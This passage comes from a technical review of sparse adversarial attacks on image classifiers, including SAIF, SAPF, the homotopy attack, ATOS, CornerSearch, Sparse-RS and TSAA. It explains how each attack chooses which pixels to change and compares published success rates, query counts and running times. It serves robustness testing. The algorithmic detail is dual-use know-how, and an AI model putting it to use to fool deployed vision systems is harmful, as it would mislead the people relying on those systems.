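The factors express the position limit exactly, but they are hard to find. Imtiaz and colleagues report that SAPF failed at every combination of limits they tried, the loosest of which allowed changes to 5,000 channel values. Zhu and colleagues report that it succeeded in every targeted ImageNet attack, but it changed 54,743 channel values on average, about 20% of the input. The two results are compatible if SAPF works mainly when it can change many values. Zhu and colleagues also had to tune the attack to bring its largest changes close to their limit of 0.05, or about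 13 levels, because the version they ran does not directly control magnitude.

### A price for each position

Zhu and colleagues' homotopy attack keeps the magnitude limit but replaces the position limit with a price λ for each changed channel value. It minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖₀

over perturbations within ε and the valid range. Each iteration first takes a gradient step to a point s and then decides separately for each position whether to keep the change. Let cᵢ be sᵢ clipped to the allowed range. The attack approximates the loss with a quadratic function of curvature M, so resetting position i costs (M/2)sᵢ², while keeping it costs (M/2)(sᵢ − cᵢ)² + λ. Keeping it is cheaper when

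sᵢ² − (sᵢ − cᵢ)² > 2λ/M.

The left side is the same gain that Croce and Hein compute. Their attack keeps the k largest gains, while the homotopy attack keeps every gain above a threshold. In the five-position example, a threshold of 100 keeps positions 2 and 3. Lowering it to 80 adds position 5, and lowering it to 50 adds position 1.

The attack starts with a penalty on the perturbation just large enough to keep it at or near zero. It then lowers the penalty in stages, starting each stage from the previous perturbation, and stops when the network gives the target label. The word "homotopy" refers to this gradual change from an easy problem to the intended one. Within each stage, an accelerated gradient method extrapolates from its two latest solutions and corrects for bad extrapolations.

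A small reduction in the sparsity penalty can suddenly admit thousands of positions, so Zhu and colleagues cap the number that may be added at each stage. They also check whether the attack is making full use of the positions already selected. If the average change is well below ε, they temporarily lower the cap and run gradient descent on those positions alone, which enlarges the changes before more positions are added.

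These two additions account for most of the sparsity. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the full method changed an average of 2,889 channel values, compared with 16,343 without the additions. Without them, lowering the penalty gradually was no better on ImageNet than an ordinary search for a good penalty, which changed 13,582 values. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the full method changed 168 values, the version without the additions 223, and the ordinary search 283.

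The attack stops at its first success, so a tester can count the positions changed in each image and compare that count with any limit k. If the count exceeds k, the attack has failed at that limit, but another perturbation that changes fewer positions may still succeed.

### Smooth penalties for both limits

ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replaces both limits with smooth penalties added to the loss. The penalty for the number of positions is

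Σ (1 − exp(−δᵢ² / 2σ²)).

A position adds nothing to the sum if it does not change, and nearly 1 if its change is large compared with σ. When σ is 4 levels, a change of 1 level adds 0.03 and a change of 12 levels adds 0.99. When σ is half a level, a change of 1 level adds 0.86. As σ shrinks, the sum approaches the number of changed positions.

The attack starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty convex and keeps it low for small changes, so many positions can change. It then shrinks σ every 200 iterations, usually by half. As σ shrinks, small changes add more to the penalty and tend to fall back towards zero. The same formula can count pixels if it adds the squares of a pixel's three channels before taking the exponential. It can also count overlapping square windows, which makes the changes cluster into patches.

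The magnitude penalty is a smooth version of the ℓ∞ norm whose gradient is concentrated almost entirely on the largest changes. In the published setting, a change a tenth of a level smaller than the largest gets about 2% of the largest change's weight, and one a full level smaller gets almost none. The penalty therefore keeps reducing whichever changes are currently largest, without a fixed ε.

At the end, ATOS rounds the perturbation to whole intensity levels, which also sets near-zero changes to zero. It then runs the network on the rounded image. If the network does not assign the target label, the attack gives the target loss more weight and starts again. Because ATOS tests the image after rounding, its success rate describes images that can be stored.

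The basic formulation includes a target label, and the untargeted version aims at the most likely wrong label in each iteration. ATOS does not guarantee that a perturbation will stay within either k or ε, so a tester who sets both limits has to check them after each run and count a success only if both are met. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* also proves that, under certain conditions, the search converges to a critical point, where the combined objective has no downhill direction. That point may not produce the target label or be the sparsest solution.

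σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, also uses a smooth count, in which each position adds δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ). Its threshold for small entries produces exact zeros during the search, without a final rounding. It has no magnitude limit beyond the valid range, and its results say little about small changes.

### SAIF: a mask and a perturbation optimised together

SAIF, the attack by Imtiaz and colleagues, multiplies a mask by a perturbation as SAPF does, but it lets the mask take fractional values. The altered image is x + s ⊙ p, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For a targeted attack, SAIF minimises the cross-entropy loss

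D(s, p) = L(f(x + s ⊙ p), t)

subject to 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1, Σ sᵢ ≤ k and |pᵢ| ≤ ε.

Both sets of constraints are convex, so the Frank-Wolfe algorithm applies. At each step, it finds the allowed point that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way towards it. The result is a weighted average of two allowed points, so convexity guarantees that it is also allowed. Projected gradient descent instead steps out of the allowed set and then returns to it.

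SAIF solves one linear problem for the perturbation p and another for the mask s. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image. By the chain rule, the gradient is s ⊙ g for the perturbation and p ⊙ g for the mask.

At the best allowed point for the perturbation, every entry is at its limit, with the sign opposite to the gradient's: vᵢ = −ε · sign(sᵢgᵢ). The published formula also adds the image x, probably by mistake, since the result would exceed ε. For the mask, a negative pᵢgᵢ means that switching position i on would lower the loss, so the best allowed point z has ones at the k positions with the most negative values and zeros elsewhere. If fewer than k values are negative, z has ones only at those positions.

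In the five-position example, suppose that p starts at (+10, +5, −10, +10, −3), where each entry goes against the gradient as far as the perturbation limit and the valid range allow. The mask gradient is then (−0.40, −0.35, −0.60, −0.20, −0.24), and its two most negative entries are at positions 3 and 1, the pair that projected gradient descent missed. SAIF finds this pair here because it ranks positions by how much their current entries in p would lower the loss, and those entries are already at their limits.

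Both variables then move by the same fraction η:

p ← p + η(v − p), s ← s + η(z − s), with η = 1 / (2ʳ√(t + 1)),

where t is the iteration number. The attack raises the whole number r until the step lowers the loss, and r never goes down again. This check is needed because each linear problem treats the other variable as fixed, and a long step in both at once could raise the loss. Imtiaz and colleagues found that SAIF usually settles within about 20 iterations, and they allowed 100.

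They chose cross-entropy after also trying a loss from Carlini and Wagner. In three targeted settings on Inception v3, attacks with cross-entropy succeeded on 100%, 100% and 90.3% of the images, compared with 97.8%, 98.3% and 89.0% for the Carlini and Wagner loss.

Other programmers have adapted SAIF for vision-language models in an implementation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. Their code starts p at the limit against the gradient, as in the example, and clips x + p to the valid range after every step, which the published constraints don't include. Where the mask is zero, the gradient for p is zero too, and the code then pulls p towards zero. As a side effect, a position outside the support gradually loses its prepared change and becomes less likely to enter the support later.

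Imtiaz and colleagues state that SAIF converges at a rate of O(1/√T) after T iterations, and repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. The rate comes from a general theorem about Frank-Wolfe on non-convex functions. It applies to the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is the largest decrease in the loss that a linear approximation predicts for a move to any other allowed point. The gap is zero when no allowed direction leads downhill. At this rate, halving the bound on the gap takes four times as many iterations.

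The theorem assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is not strictly true of networks built from piecewise linear units. Even when this assumption holds, the search may end at a point where another label still has the highest score. The guarantee is also for the set of fractional masks, which is larger than the set of perturbations that change at most k positions.

### How many positions SAIF's mask allows

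Suppose SAIF's mask in the five-position example is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), the solution to the linear problem is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and η is ½. The new mask is (½, ½, 1, 0, 0). It sums to 2, as the constraint requires, but the perturbation now changes three positions instead of two.

Each iteration can add up to k new positions to the mask. A position that the linear problem no longer returns keeps a fraction 1 − η of its mask value. Because η is always below 1, the value shrinks without reaching zero. After 20 iterations with k = 2,000, the mask could have as many as 42,000 nonzero entries, or 16% of the channel values in a 299-by-299 image. The number will be lower if the linear problem keeps returning the same positions.

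The fractional mask does not limit how many positions can change. The total change Σ sᵢ|pᵢ| cannot exceed kε, and no single change can exceed ε. Any perturbation δ that meets those two conditions also fits SAIF's constraints, with sᵢ equal to |δᵢ|/ε and pᵢ equal to ε with the sign of δᵢ. SAIF's constraints are therefore equivalent to an ℓ1 budget of kε plus a magnitude limit of ε on each change.

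For a linear model, replacing the position limit with that ℓ1 budget would make little difference. Ignoring the valid range, the best perturbation under the budget changes k positions by ε each, so it also satisfies the position limit. This makes the relaxation a sensible guide for the search. In a nonlinear network, however, the best perturbation may spread the budget over many smaller changes.

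Rounding the image to whole levels does not restore the limit either. Rounding keeps any change of at least half a level, and when ε is 10 levels, a mask entry of 0.05 is enough to produce one. A mask that sums to 2,000 can contain 40,000 such entries.

This could affect the published success rates only if Imtiaz and colleagues recorded successes without first making the mask binary or counting the nonzero changes. Their preprint is unclear about whether they did either. It defines the success rates as applying to final perturbations with at most k nonzero channel values, which suggests they counted the changes. But the algorithm ends by returning s and p, with no step that rounds the mask or removes surplus positions.

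The preprint reports sparsity of 1.12%, 0.07% and 0.037% of the input for the three magnitude limits in the untargeted tests. These figures match the k limits of 3,000, 200 and 100 divided by 268,203. They could be measured counts that reached the limit every time or the limits themselves, so they do not show how the experiments counted changes. The implementation on Hugging Face does not make the mask binary. It returns the altered image with a separate count of the nonzero changes, so users can see when the count exceeds k. Other programmers adapted this implementation, so it is not evidence of how the original experiments counted.

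SAIF's success rates are therefore rates at a nominal k until someone confirms how many positions were changed. A tester can avoid this problem by computing s ⊙ p after the last iteration, keeping the k largest changes and resetting the rest. The tester then adjusts the values at those k positions with ordinary projected gradient descent, rounds them to whole levels, and checks both the count and the label. The adjustment matters because removing the small changes may undo a successful attack, which larger changes at the remaining positions could restore.

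### Running times

The table gives average times per ImageNet image, in seconds, from three sets of authors.

| Attack | Imtiaz and colleagues | *GreedyFool* | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with a position limit | 1.5 | 3.2 | not tested |
| GreedyFool | 1.7 | 5.3 | 71 |
| SAIF | 15 | not tested | not tested |
| SAPF | 1,142 | not tested | 1,590 |
| Homotopy | 1,500 | not tested | 517 |

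The times in different columns agree only in rough order of magnitude. GreedyFool's time varies by a factor of about 42, and the homotopy attack is slower than SAPF in one comparison and three times as fast in the other. These differences arise partly because the tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues timed targeted attacks with a limit of about 13 levels, and GreedyFool keeps adding pixels until it succeeds. Imtiaz and colleagues' comparison includes SparseFool, which cannot perform targeted attacks, so at least some of their times are for untargeted attacks.

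The differences are still large enough to affect the design of a test. For 1,000 images with one target each, an attack that takes 15 seconds per image finishes in about four hours, while one that takes 1,500 seconds needs more than 17 days on the same hardware, but the slower attack may find a smaller support. In Zhu and colleagues' targeted tests, the homotopy attack took seven times as long as GreedyFool but changed a quarter as many channel values.

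Some attacks are fast only because most of the computation is done in advance, during training. TSAA uses a trained generator to produce the perturbation directly and takes 1.8 seconds per image. But it needs a separate generator for every model, magnitude limit and target class, and Imtiaz and colleagues put the pre-training time at more than seven days on a single graphics processor. SAIF could attack about 40,000 images in seven days.

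GreedyFool can use one distortion map generator to attack many models, because the generator learns only from clean and noisy images and its training does not involve the model under attack. Imtiaz and colleagues say that GreedyFool, too, needs a new generator for each model, but the training procedure in *GreedyFool* does not support this. A tester who leaves the map out, as the GreedyFool team did in some of its own experiments, does not need to train a generator at all.

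## Finding perturbations without the model's gradients

A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can either query the model with many altered images, using the outputs to guide the search, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. Queries take time, and a provider may charge for them or cap their number, so the query count matters as much as the success rate.

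One approach is to estimate the gradient and reuse a white-box attack. The tester moves the image slightly in a random direction, then equally far in the opposite direction, and uses the difference in loss to estimate the slope along that line. Each pair of queries measures only one direction, while a 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 channel values. Croce and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with projected gradient descent, allowing changes of any size at 150 whole pixels. They used 100 queries for each gradient estimate and up to 100,000 for each image. The attack reached a randomly chosen target on 0.4% of images for a VGG network and 1.4% for ResNet-50, compared with 62.8% and 67.8% with the true gradients. The more successful query attacks search over pixel positions directly.

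### Trying every pixel once

CornerSearch, the black-box attack by Croce and Hein, needs the model's score for every class. It begins by changing one pixel at a time to each of eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 255. For a 32-by-32 image, this takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries. If no single change is enough, the attack makes a separate ranking for each wrong class r, ordering the altered images z by

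f_r(z) − f_c(z),

where c is the original class. The changes at the top of a list do most to bring that class level with the original one.

The attack then combines changes from the same list. It draws k entries from the top N, choosing the entry at rank i with probability

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

Picking two ranks at random and keeping the better one gives the same distribution. With N = 100, each draw has a 1.99% chance of choosing the top entry and a 0.01% chance of choosing the last, and three quarters of the draws come from the top half. This favours strong changes but still lets the attack test many combinations. The attack starts with pairs of pixels and tries 1,000 combinations from each list. Whenever none of them works, it increases the combination size by one pixel, up to a maximum of 50.

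CIFAR-10 has ten lists, one for each wrong class and one for untargeted attacks, so each perturbation size takes 10,000 queries. With no limit on magnitude, the attack changed the label of 99.56% of correctly classified images. The median number of changed pixels was two, so about half of the searches ended within 18,192 queries.

The published algorithm stops at any wrong label, even when the combination came from a list for a different class. For a targeted test, the tester should draw only from the target's list and stop only when the model gives the target label. Trying every size from 2 to 50 takes at most 49,000 queries on top of the first 8,192. Testing a second target doesn't require repeating the first stage, because the same outputs provide the rankings for all classes.

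Under joint limits, CornerSearch changes only the candidates it tests. For each pixel, it tries the eight combinations of moving each channel up or down by ε, clipped to the valid range. With ε at 10 levels, a pixel with values (120, 250, 3) gets candidates with red at 110 or 130, green at 240 or 255, and blue at 0 or 13. The first stage still takes 8,192 queries. Because the attack measures each change after clipping, a pixel with little room to change ranks low even if the model is very sensitive to it. Testing only the extremes is reasonable when ε is small. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which presents another black-box attack, reports that about 70% of the values in its successful perturbations were at the limit of 4 levels.

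The σ-map ties each pixel's limit to the local texture and gives a colour pixel only two candidates, one brighter and one darker. This reduces the first stage to 2,048 queries, and the tester can skip any pixel the map does not allow to change.

The limits also affect whether CornerSearch or a gradient attack is stronger. Croce and Hein compared the two on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model, counting any wrong label as a success. When the attacks could change 10 pixels by any amount, CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy to 2.2% and projected gradient descent to 7.0%. When they could change 100 pixels within the σ-map, CornerSearch reduced it to 52.4% and the gradient attack to 27.6%. This is probably because small changes have to add up over many pixels. Random sampling can find a good pair of pixels but rarely a good set of several dozen, whereas a gradient gives a direction for changing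 all the pixels at once. For the version with a single ε, Croce and Hein show example images but give no success rate.

CornerSearch also needs many queries on larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, its first stage alone takes 401,408. Croce and colleagues gave it about 450,000 queries per image and let it change 150 pixels by any amount, but it reached random targets on only 3% of 100 images for VGG and 2% for ResNet-50.

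### Random swaps

Sparse-RS, the attack by Croce and colleagues, skips the survey of single pixels and uses random search.

1. It picks k pixels at random and gives each a random extreme colour.
2. It restores some of the changed pixels and gives random extreme colours to the same number of unchanged ones.
3. It queries the model and keeps the swap only if the loss has fallen.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

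The attack only tries images that meet the position limit, so it never needs to project or trim a perturbation. Each swap replaces fewer pixels as the search goes on. In the targeted ImageNet tests with k = 150, the number fell from about eight to one.

For a targeted attack, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the target label. A service that returns only its five most likely labels would often omit this probability, so the attacker could not tell which perturbations increase it.

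The table gives results for attacks that could change 150 whole pixels by any amount. The limit was 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, where the target was a random wrong class.

| Network | Criterion | Success rate | Median queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | untargeted | 100% | 25 | 171 |
| VGG | targeted | 98.2% | 4,914 | 9,895 |
| ResNet-50 | untargeted | 100% | 49 | 359 |
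| ResNet-50 | targeted | 95.6% | 6,960 | 14,470 |

Fixing the target label in advance barely lowered the success rate, but it multiplied the median number of queries by about 200 on VGG and 140 on ResNet-50. A tester who kept the untargeted attack's query limit for the targeted attack would therefore record many failures that could have been successes with more queries.

Sparse-RS also did much better than white-box projected gradient descent, which reached 62.8% and 67.8%. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the position limit, which is discrete and so suits random swaps better than continuous steps. But when k counted 150 channel values instead of pixels, the best white-box attack did better, reaching 92.8% on VGG and 94.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS. Even a tester with full access to the model therefore has reason to run both Sparse-RS and gradient attacks.

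These results provide little evidence about small changes, because Sparse-RS doesn't limit how much each pixel changes. It uses extreme colours, which move a mid-grey channel by about 127 levels. A tester could replace these colours with the ε-limited candidates from CornerSearch and keep the rest of the algorithm. But with ε at 10 levels, each change would be about a thirteenth as large, and in a linear model its effect on the scores would shrink by the same factor. The attack would probably need to change far more pixels, which would take more queries.

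### Smaller budgets and label-only access

*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) presents SA-MOO, an attack that optimises for both success and a small perturbation. It keeps a population of candidates, exchanges pixels between pairs of them, and then makes random swaps much like those in Sparse-RS. SA-MOO ranks candidates that produce the required label above those that do not. It ranks the successful candidates by ℓ2 norm and the unsuccessful ones by loss, with lower values better in both cases, so the search can keep removing changes after its first success.

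Williams and Li allowed 1,000 queries per attack on CIFAR-10, including targeted attacks, with at most 24 pixels changed. On ImageNet they allowed 5,000 queries and 150 pixels, and ran only untargeted attacks. They aimed to reduce the size of the changes as well as their number, but each entry of the perturbation can only be −1, 0 or 1, and channel values run from 0 to 1. Any nonzero entry therefore pushes a channel to the end of its range, so the search shrinks the perturbation mainly by setting entries to zero rather than by making individual changes smaller.

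Later work on query attacks has mostly applied only one of the two limits at a time. *Brusleattack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) again uses the model's scores to search for perturbations that change few positions. *GreedyPixel* tests this attack on ImageNet with 20,000 queries and up to 50 changed pixels, but no magnitude limit. It tests other attacks with the same number of queries and a magnitude limit of 4 levels, but no position limit. None of these works reports a targeted success rate for a query attack under both limits.

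The search is harder still when the model returns only a label, because most changes leave the label as it was and give the attack no sign of progress. An attack can instead start from a picture that already has the target label and restore as much of the original image as possible without losing that label. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (2022) introduces SparseEvo, an evolutionary attack for the label-only setting that needs significantly fewer queries than the earlier Pointwise attack. Limiting both the number of changed positions and the size of each change makes such a starting point hard to use, since a picture of something else will usually differ from the original at nearly every position and by far more than ε.

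### Untargeted transfer between image classifiers

Transfer attacks need no queries to the target model during the search, but the perturbation has to work on a model that wasn't used to build it. Sparse perturbations from gradient attacks often overfit the source model. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with TSAA, which trains a generator network on many images instead of optimising each perturbation separately.

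The generator outputs the size of the change to each channel value, scaled to at most ε, and a selection value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Only pixels with selection values above 0.5 change. Gradients can't pass through this threshold, so each training step applies it to a random half of the pixels and lets gradients pass through the rest. The training loss rewards errors by the source model, penalizes each selected pixel, and pushes the selection values towards 0 or 1.

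Training a generator on many images seems to help its perturbations transfer to other models. When He and colleagues instead trained a separate generator for each test image, with no magnitude limit, success on the source model, Inception v3, rose from 61% to 87%, but transfer to ResNet-50 fell from 64% to 44%.

With ε at 10 levels, TSAA perturbations from Inception v3 changed an average of 14.5% of pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 45.3% of images, counting any wrong label as a success. GreedyFool changed 18.2% of pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 10.7% of images. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3, TSAA's success rate was only 9.2%, slightly lower than GreedyFool's. Transfer also depended heavily on the number of pixels changed. From Inception v3 to ResNet-50, TSAA's success rate was 33% when it changed 8% of pixels and 87% when it changed 39%. In a 299-by-299 image, 14.5% of pixels is about 12,900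 pixels, or 38,800 channel values, so these perturbations are much less sparse than the 2,000-value attacks discussed earlier.

These percentages are averages over many images, not position limits, so some perturbations exceed them. Song and Jung (2026) measured how this affects success rates in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. They computed untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50 with ε at 10 levels and tested them on ten other networks. Five were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and five were transformers, which divide it into patches and compare them. The table gives mean success rates, first with about 10% to 13% of pixels changed on average, and then with every perturbation that changed more than 10% of pixels counted as a failure.

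| Attack | Convolutional networks, average density | Transformers, average density | All ten, at most 10% per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with a position limit | 18.8% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| GreedyFool | 15.6% | 5.9% | not reported |
| TSAA | 25.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| TSAA with density feedback | 40.8% | 12.7% | 15.7% |

TSAA beats projected gradient descent on average density but falls behind it under the strict limit, because over 60% of its perturbations change too many pixels. Song and Jung's density feedback adjusts the penalty per changed pixel after each pass through the training data, raising it when the generator changes too many pixels and lowering it when it changes too few. This restores TSAA's lead, but the best attack in the comparison still fails on about 84% of images. Both gradient attacks succeeded on every image when tested on ResNet-50 itself, so a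 failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is robust.

In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) report much higher transfer between models with far fewer changes. Their attack starts from a dense perturbation of at most 4 levels, learns a weight for each channel value, and drops the changes to values whose weights fall below a threshold. Perturbations computed on VGG-19 fooled the closely related VGG-16 on 99.1% of images, ResNet-101 on 63.3% and ResNet-152 on 55.1%.

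The final perturbation can exceed the initial limit of 4 levels. In the last step, the attack rescales every change it has kept, and a channel whose initial change was at the limit moves by its distance to the nearer end of the valid range. A value of 100 can move by 100 levels, while a value of 250 can move by only 5. These results should therefore be grouped with those of attacks that don't limit magnitude. The comparison with GreedyFool is also doubtful, because Lin and colleagues report that it succeeds only 19.2% of the time on its own source model, VGG-19, whereas He and colleagues and Song and Jung both report 100% on other networks.

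### Targeted transfer

Lin and colleagues found that targeted attacks on the source model had to change more values than untargeted ones. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the attack changed an average of 136 channel values to get every image classified as its least likely class, compared with 57 to get any wrong label. They do not give separate transfer rates for targeted attacks.

He and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 for two target classes, "vulture" and "bubble", with no limit on perturbation magnitude. The perturbations changed between 0.4% and 0.8% of pixels on average.

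| Target | Attack | Inception v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vulture | GreedyFool | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| vulture | TSAA | 34.3% | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| bubble | GreedyFool | 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| bubble | TSAA | 35.4% | 10.4% | 9.1% | 3.7% |

TSAA's untargeted perturbations, with similar sparsity and the same allowed magnitude, fooled these three networks on 46% to 86% of images. Requiring a target label therefore matters much more for transfer than it did for Sparse-RS, which could keep querying the model until it reached the target. The gap between the two targets also shows that results for these classes may not represent the other 998.

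TSAA's targeted success rate on its source model is also uncertain. Imtiaz and colleagues report 100% on Inception v3 when at most 2,000 channel values can change, but He and colleagues' perturbations changed a similar number on average and succeeded about 35% of the time. Neither team tested targeted TSAA at ε = 10, and Imtiaz and colleagues note that its published code has no targeted generators for lower magnitude limits. Song and Jung set ε = 10 but count any wrong label as a success. None of these studies therefore measured targeted transfer under limits on both the number and size of changes.

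## Measured success under different limits

Almost all measurements of targeted success under joint limits come from white-box attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers. SAIF, which optimises a mask and a perturbation together, has the highest success rates at small k. Some published figures contradict each other, so they need checking against other teams' results.

### SAIF's targeted experiment

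Imtiaz and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images on two networks, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, and picked each image's target class at random. They counted k in channel values. The table gives SAIF's reported success rates with ε at 10 levels.

| k | Share of the input | Inception v3, targeted | Inception v3, untargeted | ResNet-50, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 14.28% | 89.02% | 95.00% |
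| 2,000 | 0.75% | 44.79% | 90.00% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 1.12% | 90.29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1.86% | 100% | not reported | not reported |

On Inception v3, tripling k from 1,000 to 3,000 raises targeted success from one in seven images to nine in ten. Testing only the smallest or largest setting would therefore give a misleading picture of how well the network resists targeted attacks. ResNet-50 was easier to fool than Inception v3 at small k, in both targeted and untargeted tests.

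Imtiaz and colleagues also dropped the position limit and kept ε at 10 levels. Every targeted attack on Inception v3 then succeeded, but every perturbation changed the whole image. A magnitude limit of 10 levels therefore doesn't protect this network by itself, and the failures at k = 1,000 come from the position limit or from the difficulty of searching under it. SAIF also reached every target with k at only 600 when ε was raised to 100 or 255 levels.

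All of these rates are for a nominal k, because it is unclear whether the team counted the values that SAIF's fractional mask actually changed.

### Figures that contradict each other

Any perturbation that satisfies a limit also satisfies a looser one, so the best possible success rate cannot fall when k or ε rises. For example, a perturbation that changes 100 values by at most 100 levels also satisfies a limit of 255 levels. If a measured rate falls, the search missed perturbations that exist, or someone recorded a figure wrongly.

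SAIF's success rates do not fall when the limit is loosened, but those of some competing attacks do. In the targeted experiment on Inception v3 with k = 100, Imtiaz and colleagues report that the homotopy attack succeeded on 9.04% of images with ε at 100 levels and on none with ε at 255. If the 9.04% is right, reusing the same perturbations would have given at least that rate under the looser limit, so the 0% reflects a failed search. Running time may be the reason. The team reports 1,500 seconds per image for this attack, which comes to 87 days for a single pass over 5,000 images on one machine, so they may have cut the search short or attacked fewer images.

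Similarly, in the untargeted results with k = 200, SparseFool changed the label of 48.90% of images when ε was 100 levels, but only 32.14% when ε was 255. The rate for k = 100 with ε at 255 levels is also 32.14%, which suggests a copying error.

Imtiaz and colleagues also report far lower success for projected gradient descent with a position limit than Dong, Chen and colleagues do in *GreedyFool*. In *GreedyFool*, the attack ran on Inception v3 with no magnitude limit and changed the label of 61.11% of ImageNet images by altering 50 whole pixels, or 150 channel values. Imtiaz and colleagues report 7.80% under a looser limit of 200 channel values, also of any magnitude. Their table marks the attack as black-box, although it normally uses the model's gradients, so they may have run a weaker version. The two papers' results for the GreedyFool attack are closer. With ε at 10 levels, Dong and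 colleagues report 85.57% untargeted success for at most 1,000 pixels, and Imtiaz and colleagues report 77.25% for at most 3,000 channel values.

SAIF's results on CIFAR-10 raise a different doubt. Imtiaz and colleagues attacked a VGG-16 network with 10,000 test images and report that SAIF changed the label of 91.20% of them with k = 1 and no magnitude limit beyond the valid range. Taken literally, this means changing one number out of 3,072 is enough for nine images in ten. In the same test, SparseFool reached 10.78% and GreedyFool 0%. Su and colleagues, who could change a whole pixel to any colour, reached 31.4% on their own VGG16. Their black-box search was short and their network was different, but neither seems enough to explain a threefold difference. A fractional mask that sums to 1 while changing many values could produce SAIF's rate. The claim can be tested with only 6,144 queries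 per image, by setting each channel value in turn to 0 and to 255.

On CIFAR-10, the best possible targeted rate is at least a ninth of the untargeted rate. Each image has nine wrong classes, and if an untargeted attack succeeds, at least one of them is reachable, so a random target has at least a one in nine chance of being reachable. With k = 30 and ε at 10 levels, SAIF's untargeted rate is 90.32%, so at least 10% of random targets should be reachable, but its targeted rate is 5.46%. Either the targeted search missed about half of the solutions that exist, or the untargeted rate is too high. On ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, the bound is only about 0.1%, which is too low to be a useful check.

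SAIF's lead over the other attacks in these tables is therefore poor evidence of how much better it is, and the other attacks' low scores are poor evidence that the networks resist them. None of this disproves the targeted ImageNet rates.

### Targeted results in the other attacks' own papers

Imtiaz and colleagues report that the competing targeted attacks failed completely at k = 2,000 under a tight magnitude limit, and that GreedyFool needed a much larger k at small ε. The teams that designed these attacks also tested them with random targets on Inception v3.

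| Attack | Limit on magnitude | Positions changed | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 10 levels | at most 1,000 pixels | 8.20% |
| GreedyFool | 10 levels | at most 2,000 pixels | 31.24% |
| GreedyFool | 10 levels | at most 4,000 pixels | 70.63% |
| Homotopy | 12.75 levels | 2,706 channel values on average | 100% |
| SAPF | none, average peak of 9.4 levels | 56,218 channel values on average | 100% |

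The two papers broadly agree on GreedyFool. The attack selects whole pixels, so 2,000 channel values correspond to about 667 pixels. Dong and colleagues report 1.60% success for 400 pixels and 8.20% for 1,000, and a rate between these is close to complete failure. The attack might succeed more often without the distortion map, which excludes 30% of the image. Dong and colleagues used the map in their main untargeted tests and probably in the targeted ones.

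Their results also show that raising the magnitude limit above 100 levels had little effect. With 1,000 pixels, GreedyFool's targeted success rose from 8.20% at 10 levels to 84.29% at 100, but only to 84.86% at 255. Many channel values cannot move much more than 100 levels before they reach the end of the valid range. With 2,000 pixels, the rate was slightly lower at 255 levels (93.82%) than at 100 (95.88%). This difference must again come from the search, since GreedyFool adds pixels in batches at the lower limit and one at a time at the higher.

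Dong and colleagues compared GreedyFool with projected gradient descent, which reached only 0.25% of targets with 4,000 pixels and ε at 10 levels. The comparison was uneven because, at that magnitude, they used the version of projected gradient descent with the σ-map, a further limit that did not apply to GreedyFool.

The homotopy attack does much better in its own paper than in the SAIF experiment. Zhu and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images with nine random targets each and succeeded on all 900. They let the number of positions vary, so they have no success rate for a fixed k, but SAIF's rates can be converted to a comparable average. If 14.28% of images need at most 1,000 values, another 30.51% at most 2,000, another 45.50% at most 3,000 and the rest at most 5,000, the average is at most about 2,600. That is close to the homotopy attack's average of 2,706, although SAIF used a tighter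 ε of 10 levels rather than 12.75. In a linear model, lowering ε to 10 levels would raise the homotopy attack's average to at least 3,450. SAIF may therefore be the sparser attack, if its nominal k is accurate, but by a much smaller margin than in its own paper's comparison.

Fan and colleagues chose SAPF's large number of perturbed positions, k, to match an older attack by Carlini and Wagner so that they could compare the sizes of the changes. They also ran SAPF on ImageNet with k from 100 to 50,000, raising the magnitude each time until the attack succeeded. The largest change grew as k shrank. SAPF can therefore succeed with far fewer positions if larger changes are allowed, so its failure at every setting in the SAIF experiment, including those with no real magnitude limit, was probably due to how the attack was configured.

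SAPF's perturbations have an average ℓ1 norm of 112 on the 0-to-1 scale, spread over 56,218 values, so the average change is about half an intensity level. Rounding the image to whole levels when saving it would erase many of these changes and could lower the success rate.

The homotopy attack's perturbations also have an average ℓ1 norm (total change) of 112, although they change about a twentieth as many values. SAIF's limits allow a total change of up to kε, which is 78 for 2,000 values at 10 levels and 118 for 3,000. Its targeted success rises from 44.79% to 90.29% over this range. Three separately designed attacks thus needed a similar total change to reach a random target on the same network. This supports using SAIF's targeted rates as a measure of the total change needed, but it doesn't show how many positions SAIF used.

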